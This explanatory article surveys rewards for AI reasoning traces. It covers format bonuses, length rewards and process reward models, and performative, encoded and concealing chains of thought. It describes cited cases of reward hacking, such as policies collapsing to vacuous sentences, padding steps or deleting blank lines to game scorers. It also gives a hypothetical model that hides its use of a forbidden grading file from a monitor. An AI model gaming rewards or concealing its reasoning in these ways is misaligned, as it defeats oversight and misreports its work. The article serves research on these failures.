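# Rewarding the form of AI reasoning and the risk of performative traces

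## What parts of a model's reasoning can be rewarded, and what is a performative trace?

Large language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is drawn at random according to those probabilities. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have trained many models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning is called the model's trace, or chain of thought.

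Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, where the model is called a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A reward is a number that a program, a person or another model assigns to a response, and training makes high-reward responses more probable. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result, while a process reward depends on the trace. Process rewards are appealing for the same reason that a teacher who marks a student's working can correct more than a teacher who marks only the answer. The risk is that the model learns to write reasoning that scores well but reaches its answer some other way.

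### One training update

Rejection sampling is the crudest version of the idea. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes it as sampling several responses to a prompt, ranking them, discarding all but the best, and training the model to imitate what is left. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also learns from the poor responses. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

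A GRPO update starts with a group of responses to the same question (64 of them in the DeepSeekMath experiments). The training program scores each response, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose two responses in a group of eight are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 while a wrong one gets 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the correct responses a little more probable and those of the wrong ones a little less. To keep the update from going too far, the training objective caps the gain from changing any one probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

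In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and sets the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

Under an outcome reward, every token in a response gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces an unnecessary paragraph in a correct solution as strongly as the decisive step, and penalizes a sound opening in a failed solution as strongly as the mistake that caused the failure. If all eight responses fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

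### What the reward can depend on

A general form of the reward, with weights a and b that the developer chooses, is

R = R_outcome + a·R_format + b·R_process

R_outcome depends on the final answer alone. R_format depends on surface structure that a simple pattern match can check: whether the trace sits between the required tags, whether the answer is in a box, and whether the reasoning section contains anything. R_process covers everything else that depends on the trace, from a count of its length to a judgement on each step. Strictly speaking, a format reward is also a process reward, but it is so easy to compute and so common that it deserves its own term. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists the rewards behind 15 open models from attempts to replicate DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. Eight combined accuracy with format, five used accuracy alone, two added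 a reward for length, and none used a step scorer.

The weights mean less than they appear to. Take the group of eight again, and suppose that all the answers are wrong but two responses have the right tags. With a = 0.1, those two earn 0.1 and the rest earn 0. The mean and the standard deviation both shrink by a factor of ten, the advantages come out at +1.73 and −0.58 exactly as before, and the update pushes as hard towards tags as it earlier pushed towards correct answers. So on questions too hard for the model, a small format reward can supply the entire signal. Once every response has the tags, the term adds the same constant to every score and subtracting the mean removes it. (Zhang and colleagues also describe Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division by the standard deviation. There the weight keeps its ordinary meaning.)

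A developer who wants to reward the trace can attach the reward to four different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

- **Format.** The tags, the box, the non-empty section.
- **Presence of steps.** A reward can count steps or tokens. One length reward that Zhang and colleagues describe favours longer reasoning when the answer is wrong and shorter reasoning when it is right. Such a reward can also arrive by accident. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the step-level training objective as a sum of step scores, and if the scores are all positive then more steps make a bigger sum.
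- **A scorer's approval.** A process reward model, or PRM, is a learned model that scores each step. In the standard design that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, set out, it takes the problem and the steps so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. Its training labels may come from people, from stronger models, or from sampling many continuations of a step and counting how many reach the right answer.
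- **Compliance with a rubric.** Here a judge model applies a weighted checklist to the text, and the reward is the weighted total.

The last two can overlap. The labelling criteria in *VersaPRM* (2025), which scores reasoning steps in several subjects, amount to a checklist for single steps. A "good" step must be correct, verifiable, appropriate in context and insightful. A step that is correct but redundant, such as the criteria's example "Good job!", still counts as "OK".

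### From marked steps to rule-based rewards

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned by imitating solutions written by people. Their error rates on final answers were similar, at 23.5% for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for the imitation-trained model, but their traces differed. Among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's contained at least one bad step, compared with 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. In one example, which the researchers chose to illustrate such errors, a solution reaches the right number of face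 masks using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

Those trace figures are noisy. They fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if only errors marked by both human raters count, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough, though the first figure is higher in both cases. But imitating human solutions is not a process reward under the formula above. When the same team trained models against learned scorers, trace error was about the same with a scorer trained only on final-answer labels (3.4%) as with one trained on step labels (3.8%). Their explanation was that it was easier for the scorer to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They thought this might be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

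*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which came from OpenAI about six months later, is the best-known case for step labels. The researchers had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to harder problems. They trained one scorer on these labels and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of many sampled solutions. On recent exam questions that neither scorer could have seen, the step-trained scorer picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time and the answer-trained scorer 63.8%. The two training sets were not directly comparable, but a smaller experiment with matched data gave the same ranking.

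"Let's Verify Step by Step" explicitly leaves out training the solution-writing model against the scorer. This is a large gap for the present question, because a scorer that only chooses among finished solutions is never tested against a policy that adapts to its mistakes. The paper scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, rather than adding them. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 while five give 0.77, so padding lowers the score. The labelling is also relevant to padding, because in an early phase labellers built up solutions from steps that nobody had marked as wrong, and often ended up with long runs of reasonable steps that made "frustratingly slow progress".

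*DeepSeekMath* then used step scores during training. In its step-scored version of GRPO, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that follow. This version beat the outcome-scored version on two benchmarks. But by the time the company published its R1 model in January 2025, it had stopped using learned scorers for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains that retraining the scorers took a lot of compute and complicated training, and that the scorers were open to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that a model could raise its measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The first model in the series, R1-Zero, trained on an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight, which corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0 in the formula above. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6%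 to 77.9%.

This success made rule-based rewards the standard recipe. DeepSeek did grade parts of R1's reasoning, though people often say that nobody did. Even R1-Zero had a format reward. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language, and accepted a slight loss of performance in return for readable text. Its safety reward model also scored the whole response, including the trace. DeepSeek restricted only the helpfulness scorer to the final summary, so as to interfere less with the reasoning.

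### Why developers still want to reward the trace

Feedback on the answer alone is sparse. Lightman and colleagues point out that most sampled solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so one more failing mark tells us little, whereas a step label shows where the solution went wrong. Answer-only feedback can also reward wrong working that reaches the right answer, as in the face-mask problem. A student learning the method, or a reader deciding whether to trust a result, needs the working to be right.

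Many tasks, such as writing a research plan or giving careful advice, have no reference answer that a program can check. As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggested using outcome feedback where success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere. This still seems sensible.

But "elsewhere" is also where the developer has the least to check the scorer against. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a PRM is another learned judge, and so reintroduces for steps the vulnerability to gaming that RLVR had removed for answers. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly warns about policies that exploit quirks of the scorer. Both papers promote their own alternatives, but DeepSeek's engineers had come to much the same view from practice.

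### Wrong, performative and concealing traces

A performative trace looks like deliberation but does little or nothing to determine the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the term for what a model writes when it is already confident of its answer internally but continues as if it were not. In two large open models, they found much more of this on general-knowledge questions, which mostly test recall, than on graduate-level science questions. The same model can therefore produce a performative trace on one question and genuine reasoning on another.

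A performative trace is easy to confuse with two other failures. Suppose three models are asked for 17 × 6, and all correctly answer 102.

The first model works out 17 × 6 by writing: "20 × 6 is 126. 17 is 4 less than 20, and 4 × 6 is 24. 126 − 24 is 102." The trace contains two mistakes that cancel out, but the model did use it to reach the answer. If someone changed the 24 to 30, this model would answer 96.

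The second model writes, "10 × 6 is 60. 7 × 6 is 42. 60 + 42 is 102." Every step is correct, but the trace is performative because the model had already reached 102 before writing it and would still answer 102 if someone changed the 42 to 52.

The third model writes exactly what the second one wrote, but it found the answer in a grading file it was not supposed to open. The trace doesn't mention the file, so it hides where the answer came from.

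An outcome reward gives all three models full marks, and so does a format reward if the tags are in place. A flawless step scorer would mark down only the first model, the one that used its written steps to reach its answer. The second and third traces are identical, and a model that did work through the multiplication could have written the same words, so no reward computed from the text alone can distinguish these three kinds of model. Whether an answer depends on its trace is a fact about the model's computation, and researchers have to test for it in other ways, such as cutting traces short or altering them.

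Similar wording is weak evidence about whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote for opposite answers to the same question. With the framing phrases removed, those traces were still about 96% as similar as traces for the same answer. This is consistent with the text having little effect on the decision, but it could also be because any two discussions of one question share most of their content, and a single deciding sentence may barely change the similarity score.

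A trace can also hide a model's reasoning while contributing to its answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes "post-hoc" reasoning, which the model did not need, from "encoded" reasoning, in which the model works towards the answer using a private convention, such as a codebook, that an ordinary reader cannot follow. In the paper's third category, "internalised" reasoning, the model uses the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, but the words don't express the reasoning. Cutting such a trace short could change the answer even if rewording it would not.

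Concealment matters most to people who hope to supervise AI systems by having another model, a monitor, read the systems' traces. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as cheating. Training that penalises what a model writes can reduce monitorability. A monitor could work out exactly where the arithmetic went wrong from the first model's trace, but the third model's trace would contain a correct multiplication and no sign of the file.

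## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for format?

A format reward doesn't distinguish performative traces from genuine ones, but it can still change a model's behaviour a great deal, partly because of how GRPO scales rewards.

### Added and gated bonuses

Suppose a model writes four wrong responses to a hard problem but puts two of the answers in a box as instructed. If the format bonus is added even when the answer is wrong, normalisation cancels the bonus's size, as in the group of eight above. A bonus of either 0.5 or 0.1 gives the two boxed responses an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. If the bonus counts only when the answer is right, all four responses score zero and the model learns nothing about format from this problem.

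The size of an added bonus starts to matter once the answers differ in correctness. If one of the two boxed answers is right, the boxed wrong answer has an advantage of 0 with the larger bonus and −0.43 with the smaller one. A small weight therefore helps keep format in the background on problems that the model sometimes solves, but not on problems that it never solves.

Giving the bonus only to correct answers removes it on those unsolved problems, but the same effect occurs on easy problems. If all four answers are right and two are in boxes, a bonus of 0.1 gives rewards of 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. This is mostly harmless for boxes, but more worrying when the bonus rewards extra steps.

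Many RLVR systems use a stricter gate, which gives 1 to a response that is both right and correctly formatted and 0 to everything else. A right answer outside the box then scores the same as a wrong one. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, work out how much this blurs the signal. If a fraction p_f of responses have the right format and a fraction p_c have the right answer, independently of each other, then the share of the reward's variance that still reflects correctness once format is held fixed is

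(1 − p_c) / (1 − p_f·p_c)

When both fractions are one half, the share is two thirds. It rises to 91% when nine in ten responses have the right format, so the blurring is worst early in training.

Their alternative gives +1 for a right answer in the required place, 0 for a wrong answer there, and −1 for no answer there, plus a small score for meaning. But on the four wrong responses above, the main term comes to 0, 0, −1 and −1, which normalises to +1, +1, −1 and −1 again. Scoring the two kinds of failure differently brings back the format signal that the gate had removed. The full method held up better than ordinary GRPO when the researchers reworded the prompts, but so did ordinary GRPO trained on several prompt templates. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show that the new reward is needed on top of those templates.

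### How far format alone can go

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, without an answer key. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 whenever the final answer was well-formed mathematics, whether or not it was correct. A second run used the ordinary reward for correct answers.

The two runs improved together for about 15 training steps. The researchers attribute roughly 85% of the improvement in this phase to learning the format, though their introduction gives a similar figure for a slightly different quantity, the share of the total gain that arrives in those first steps. After that, the format-only run barely improved through step 100, as expected from the arithmetic once nearly every response has the right format.

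Despite the plateau, the format reward alone gives some models final scores surprisingly close to those from the correctness reward. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, and the last column is the format-only gain divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Starting model | Before training | Format reward only | Correctness reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
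| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama family) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral family) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

These averages are rough, partly because one of the three benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions. Still, the Llama and Mistral models lost far more than the Qwen models did when the answer key was removed. The Qwen models may have already seen some of the test questions. But on three newer or cleaner benchmarks, the 7B model went from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format reward and 16.3% with the correctness reward, so contamination doesn't seem to explain the result.

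The format-trained model probably didn't learn mathematics from its reward, which doesn't depend on whether the mathematics is right. Given 64 attempts at each problem in the MATH500 benchmark, the untrained 7B model and the format-trained model each solved 94.0% of the problems at least once, and the correctness-trained model solved 94.4%. Xin and colleagues conclude that training mostly helped the model deliver answers it could already reach, and they expect little gain from the method when the starting model is weak.

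### The same answer in a different place

Some of that improved delivery may just be the model writing its answer where the grading program can find it. Most benchmarks use a short program, called an answer extractor, to pick the answer out of the model's text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much this matters when models trained on mathematics appear to improve at other subjects.

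On one multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed, the untrained model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The RL-trained version put a B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marked the first one wrong. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, that extractor showed a 30.6-point gain in accuracy after training. Lyu rescored the same outputs with an extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer with or without a box, and found a gain of 9.8 points, so the other 20.8 points were format gain.

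Lyu repeated the comparison for four released pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, using answer extractors copied from public code. The average gain was 22.5 points with these extractors but 4.0 when the responses were reread with the new one, so 82% of the reported gain came from a change in where the answer appeared. Lyu checked the new extractor by having language models that shared no code with it read a sample of the responses, which gave a figure of 77%. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the share was still 79%.

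The 82% figure does not directly measure how much of a published gain is real, because Lyu generated fresh outputs and did not reproduce any published evaluation. It also depends heavily on the extractor. The outputs behind the 30.6-point gain showed a gain of 1.0 points with an extractor that also picks up letters in ordinary text, and a loss of 1.8 points with one that looks for a line beginning "Answer:". On a 32-billion-parameter model pair trained with a different recipe, the format share was about 2%, with a wide margin of error. The base model in that pair already boxed nearly every answer when asked to.

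In mathematics, Lyu's models boxed almost every answer before and after training, so the extractors that read only boxes showed almost no format gain. But better formatting seems to have mattered in Xin and colleagues' experiment. When they sampled answers to MATH500 at random, the untrained model got the format right 87.3% of the time and the answer right 61.7% of the time. Format-only training raised these to 96.3% and 70.1%. If misformatted answers never counted as right, and the newly formatted ones were right as often as those already formatted correctly, then better formatting alone would account for about 6.4 of the 8.4 points gained. This rough estimate leaves some room for other changes, such as less rambling.

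A learned format can also interfere with following instructions. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) rewarded a 7B model for correct answers in boxes, then asked it to write its answers after four hash signs instead. Before training, the model complied 95% of the time. In four of five training runs, compliance fell by between 35 and 74 percentage points, and almost every response that ignored the request used a box. In the fifth run, compliance rose slightly, and the reason seems to be unknown.

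The same researchers found that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the measured gain from training depended heavily on the grader. Under a strict grader, which accepts only answers after the hash signs, training raised a 1.5B model's score from 11.1% to 75.4%. Under a lenient grader, which falls back on the last number in the response, the score rose by only 4.6 points. Rephrasing the prompt raised the untrained model's strict score to 54.4%, so most of the gain under strict grading was available without training.

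### When good format discourages work

A format reward can distract a model, and it can also make the model do less. *FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by looking up the parts it needs. At each turn the model writes a thought and then an action, which can be to fetch frames from a stretch of the video, look up the frame number at a given time, or give its answer.

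The researchers first tried including a format reward, and the model quickly stopped using the look-up actions. They explain that a large format reward, comparable to the accuracy reward, makes a bare answer the safe choice. Even a random guess earns the format reward, while every look-up is another chance to make a syntax error and get nothing. Suppose each look-up carries a 10% risk of an error. Three look-ups then put 27% of the format reward at risk, and if that reward is as large as the accuracy reward, looking at the video has to raise accuracy by at least 27 points to be worth it. (The real bar is higher, because a failed look-up loses the accuracy reward too.)

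He et al. dropped the format reward because a malformed action already ended the attempt and forfeited any reward for a correct answer.

A model might also skip its reasoning altogether. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using models against a safety checklist that covers their tool calls and final responses. They added a penalty of 0.6 for an empty trace in the final response because a model "may omit the reasoning trace entirely" as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria. They describe this as a risk and don't report how often it happened. The risk is plausible because 2,000 of their 2,353 training cases were harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse without writing much.

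The checklist score runs from −1 to 1, and a response that satisfies every item but has no trace gets 0.4. That is a large penalty, but a single word in the trace is enough to avoid it. The penalty also cancels out when it applies to all eight responses in a group, so it can stop a model from drifting towards empty traces but couldn't correct one that had already stopped writing traces.

### Paying for the presence of reasoning

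An obvious next step is to reward more than a non-empty section. He and colleagues gave their video model a bonus of 0.2 for looking up a frame number, whether or not its final answer was correct. The traces degenerated into lines such as "I need to find the question's question." In one case the model looked up the same moment three times and got the same frame number each time before answering. The researchers say that the model had found an easy way to collect reward. That explanation fits the first look-up, but the model could receive the bonus only once per attempt, so the repeats added no reward and look more like a general breakdown.

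They also tried adding a reward of 0.2 for each extra turn, up to 0.6. The average number of turns climbed above three and then collapsed at around step 270, by which point the model's thoughts just copied its actions. Giving the bonus only for correct answers didn't help, and that run collapsed at around step 170. The researchers blame the general instability of training over many turns. Limiting the bonus to correct answers may also have contributed, because when every answer in a group is correct, the number of turns is the only thing left to reward.

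Restricting the bonus to correct answers did prevent collapse when the bonus was for using particular actions at least once. But the model still learned some senseless look-ups, such as deciding in its thought to examine one stretch of video and then fetching another. The final version therefore added a rule-based check that gives zero to any attempt with repeated or inconsistent actions, so the reward depended on much more than whether a step was present.

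Rewards for length have a similar record. Xin and colleagues tested one formula that adds a reward proportional to length to the correctness reward, and by step 54 more than half of the responses were running into the length limit. Their own length reward, which they combined with the format reward, is highest for responses of half the maximum length. With this combination the 7B model averaged 56.8%, compared with 53.0% with the correctness reward, but the Llama and Mistral models did slightly better with the correctness reward. Words such as "wait" and "check" became more common. The researchers warn that more reflective language doesn't reliably mean better performance, and they found responses that repeated phrases, possibly because repetition increased the length reward.

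A presence reward, then, can only ensure that the model writes some text in its trace. This is useful because an outcome reward can only improve reasoning that the model writes. But any text that passes the check earns the same reward, whether it is a calculation the model relies on, a justification for an answer it had already chosen, or filler. Training needs another signal to favor calculations the model relies on.

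### Does format need its own reward?

There are two good arguments for a format reward. First, the checker can't give credit for an answer it can't find, and people or programs that use the output later also need to find the answer. Second, early in training, a format bonus moves the model towards responses that the checker can read, even on problems the model never solves.

The usual reply is that the task reward is enough to enforce format, because an unreadable answer gets no reward. The evidence for this is fairly strong. In the MATH500 comparison by Xin and colleagues, the correctness reward alone raised the share of well-formatted responses from 87.3% to 95.0%, almost as high as the 96.3% from rewarding format directly. It also produced more correct answers, 74.0% compared with 70.1%. The boxing habit that Chang and colleagues found is unwelcome, but it is further evidence, because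 the model learned it from a reward for correct answers.

*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relied on the task reward for a much more elaborate format. The model reasons in rounds and ends each one with a summary that replaces the earlier reasoning. If it breaks the format, the attempt stops and the checker grades its last output. The reward has no format term, only correctness and, in some runs, a multiplier that favours fewer rounds. With the correctness reward alone, a 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.5% to 50.9%.

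But Yan and colleagues first trained this model to imitate examples of reasoning in rounds, so it didn't have to discover the format through trial and error. He and colleagues likewise started their video model on 2,392 worked examples. If a model almost never produces a readable answer, the task reward has little to reinforce, so a few examples or a temporary format bonus seem sensible. Once the model can follow the format, the case for continuing to reward the format is weak. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a handbook based on small-scale training runs, advises making the reward conditional on correctness once a model starts to exploit a reward with several parts.

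InftyThink+ also helps separate having the right form from having useful content. The researchers replaced the model's summaries with ones written by another model. After imitation training alone, the replacements raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4%, but after reinforcement learning they lowered it from 50.9% to 48.4%. Imitation had taught the model to write summaries in the right place, and the reward for correct answers then made those summaries more useful to the model than the other model's.

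## What happens when a learned model scores each step?

A process reward model (PRM) should reward good steps, not the mere presence of steps. PRMs do this fairly well when they choose among finished solutions. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of the field, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that PRMs often make this choice better than scorers that judge a whole solution at once, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. In training, any kind of step that the PRM overrates tends to become more common.

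### What the scorer learns to predict

A PRM usually starts out as an ordinary language model. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with one that outputs a single number. They then trained it on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, first adjusting only the new layer and then the whole network. If the label y is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and the scorer's output is r, a standard training loss is

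−y·log(r) − (1 − y)·log(1 − r)

A good step adds 0.11 to the loss if it scores 0.9 and 1.20 if it scores 0.3. Training therefore moves the scores of good steps towards 1 and those of bad steps towards 0.

Liu and colleagues point out that a "good" step can mean two things. Some PRMs estimate whether a step is correct. Others estimate its value, meaning the chance that a solution continuing from it will reach the right answer. Labels from sampled continuations measure value. They are cheaper than human labels but depend on the model that writes the continuations, which may recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that such labels are often worse than human ones.

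A sentence like "Let's work through this carefully" would score differently under the two meanings. Nothing in it is wrong, so a perfect correctness scorer would give it full marks. A perfect value scorer would give it about the same score as the problem statement alone, because it brings the solution no closer.

Some newer PRMs write a short critique of a step before scoring it. Liu and colleagues find that these are generally better at selecting solutions than PRMs that output only a number, but they are slower, which matters when training needs scores for thousands of traces.

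### Turning step scores into one reward

The developer also has to decide how to combine the step scores. Suppose an honest attempt has three steps, scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The table compares this attempt with the same attempt followed by five empty steps that score 0.9 each, and with a single empty sentence that scores 1.0.

| Trace | Last step | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
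| Honest attempt plus five empty steps | 0.9 | 6.5 | 0.81 | 0.3 |
| One vacuous sentence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Padding more than triples the sum but leaves the minimum at 0.3. The vacuous sentence scores below the honest attempt under the sum but well above it under the minimum, so taking the minimum stops rewarding padding but still rewards empty steps. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, has the same weakness, since a single step at 1.0 beats any longer trace with a doubtful step in it. The last-step column looks bad in both cases, but it assumes that the scorer gives 0.9 to an empty step after a doubtful one. A good value scorer would give that step a lower score, because the solution would still be likely to fail.

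Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove the general version for the mean and the minimum. If a trace has k steps with average score r, then appending m steps with average score u changes the mean by

m / (k + m) × (u − r)

Adding steps to a trace raises the mean step score whenever the new steps score above the existing average, even if they are pointless. It can't raise the minimum, because the lowest-scoring step is still there. But a policy can raise the minimum by rewriting that step or leaving it out.

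The choice also affects individual steps in reinforcement learning. Under the sum, a step's credit is its own score plus all later scores. Cheng and colleagues give an example from training, a nine-step response that gets a problem about rotating a complex number wrong. Its first three steps score well but only discuss how to proceed. Before any baseline correction, the sum gives the opening step a credit of +2.54 and the first wrong step −1.07. The update therefore makes the discussion more likely and the attempted solution less likely, and a policy trained on many such examples will learn to plan without solving anything.

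### Training against the scorer alone

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested what happens when a PRM provides the entire reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on AIME 2024 problems and tracked its accuracy separately. One run used a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from the Skywork series, which estimates the chance of success, so the reward was the last step's score. The other used Qwen's 7-billion-parameter mathematics PRM, which looks for the first error, so the reward was the lowest step score.

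In the Skywork run, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. To find out how much of the reward came from style, the researchers took the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, and reworded them without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's solutions averaged 0.246, so training had added 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%.

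The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because rewording preserves a trace's length, structure and sequence of claims, which a scorer can also overrate. The researchers call the resulting style "performative complexity", meaning elaborate but flawed reasoning. They didn't test whether the policy's answers depended on these traces, so the traces may not be performative in the stricter sense.

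When the same team reworded ordinary solutions, the score from a larger Skywork PRM fell by only 0.02 on average. If the smaller PRM behaves similarly, most of the 0.169 drop is due to what the policy learned rather than to rewording itself. That would also mean a scorer can look insensitive to style on ordinary text and still reward style heavily once a policy has trained against it.

In the Qwen run, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This is the vacuous sentence from the table. It contains no errors, so a scorer that looks for errors has nothing to penalize, and using the minimum did not protect against it.

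These runs are an unusually harsh test. The policy was small and the problems were very hard for it. If a policy almost never writes a correct solution, no reward can reinforce correct solutions, so the flat accuracy says little about the PRMs. The rise in reward is better evidence, because an accurate scorer would have kept giving low scores to bad solutions. The PRM was also the only source of reward, with no answer check to penalise a reply that solved nothing. (The team separately found that optimised strings of tokens could inflate the smaller Skywork PRM's scores, but a policy in training is unlikely to write such strings.)

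### Taking the minimum during training

Cheng and colleagues' experiments are a fairer test of the minimum. They trained larger policies, with up to 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 easier competition problems. Their PRM also slightly beat the best earlier result on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first error in a solution.

Their method, PURE, credits each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one with that lowest score, and gives later steps no credit. In practice they use a smooth approximation, a weighted sum of the step scores in which a score r has a weight proportional to exp(−r/0.1). For the honest attempt above, this gives 0.305 instead of 0.3, and padding it with the five empty steps raises the total only to 0.312.

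With the sum, training collapsed at around step 25, and by step 80 the policy averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives the average accuracy with three kinds of reward. In the last column, the policy got PRM scores on every problem and a correctness reward on a random tenth of them.

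| Starting model | Before training | Correctness reward | PRM with minimum | PRM with minimum, plus some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with the PRM alone, which never checks an answer, roughly matched training with the answer key and took about 30% of the steps. But Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so the PRM-only scores leave out what happened later. Around step 270, the reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The policy had started to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing.

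The researchers observed this in all their PRM-only experiments. They attribute it to the scorer's architecture, which reads from left to right and scores each step using only the text so far. When it scores "Thank you.", nothing in that text shows that the solution will end there. The collapse onto an empty reply took longer here than in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, but it happened even with a stronger policy and easier problems, so their small policy and hard problems do not fully explain it.

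The definition of a step created another loophole. The scoring program started a new step at every blank line, and one version of the method compared each response with the average score per step, which put responses with many steps at a disadvantage. The policy learned to leave out blank lines, so a whole solution counted as one very long step.

Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems prevented the empty replies in the main run. It also gave the best average for all three models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 5 points higher than with the correctness reward, but 4.5 of those points came from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 questions. The other two models' gains were smaller but depended less on a single benchmark.

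Even when some answers are available for checking, the balance between the process reward and the correctness reward matters. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process reward, training collapsed at step 365. Long, repetitive responses had begun to reach correct answers and earn the correctness reward, and the process reward model (PRM) did not score them lower for the repetition. The collapse came only about five updates after the first of these responses. Withholding the correctness reward from them didn't help much, because the policy began repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the repetition detector missed.

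### Counting the score only when the result is right

A stricter remedy is to ignore the process reward unless the final result is correct. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, did this for programming, using a method that an earlier version of their paper called Posterior-GRPO. The reward is

R = R_format + R_outcome + (R_process if the program passes every test, otherwise 0)

R_format and R_outcome are each 0 or 1, and R_process lies between 0 and 1. The scorer gives one score to the whole reasoning section, so strictly speaking it is not a process reward model (PRM), which would score each step. A language model wrote improved and degraded versions of a piece of reasoning, and the scorer was trained to prefer the better one.

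Simply adding the three terms would give 2.1 to a correct program with reasoning that scores 0.1, and 2.0 to a wrong program with reasoning that scores 1.0. The policy could then gain almost as much by raising its reasoning score as by fixing its code. When Fan and colleagues tried this, the process reward climbed to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while performance on new programming problems stalled. Weighting the process reward by the share of tests passed also did worse than the strict rule.

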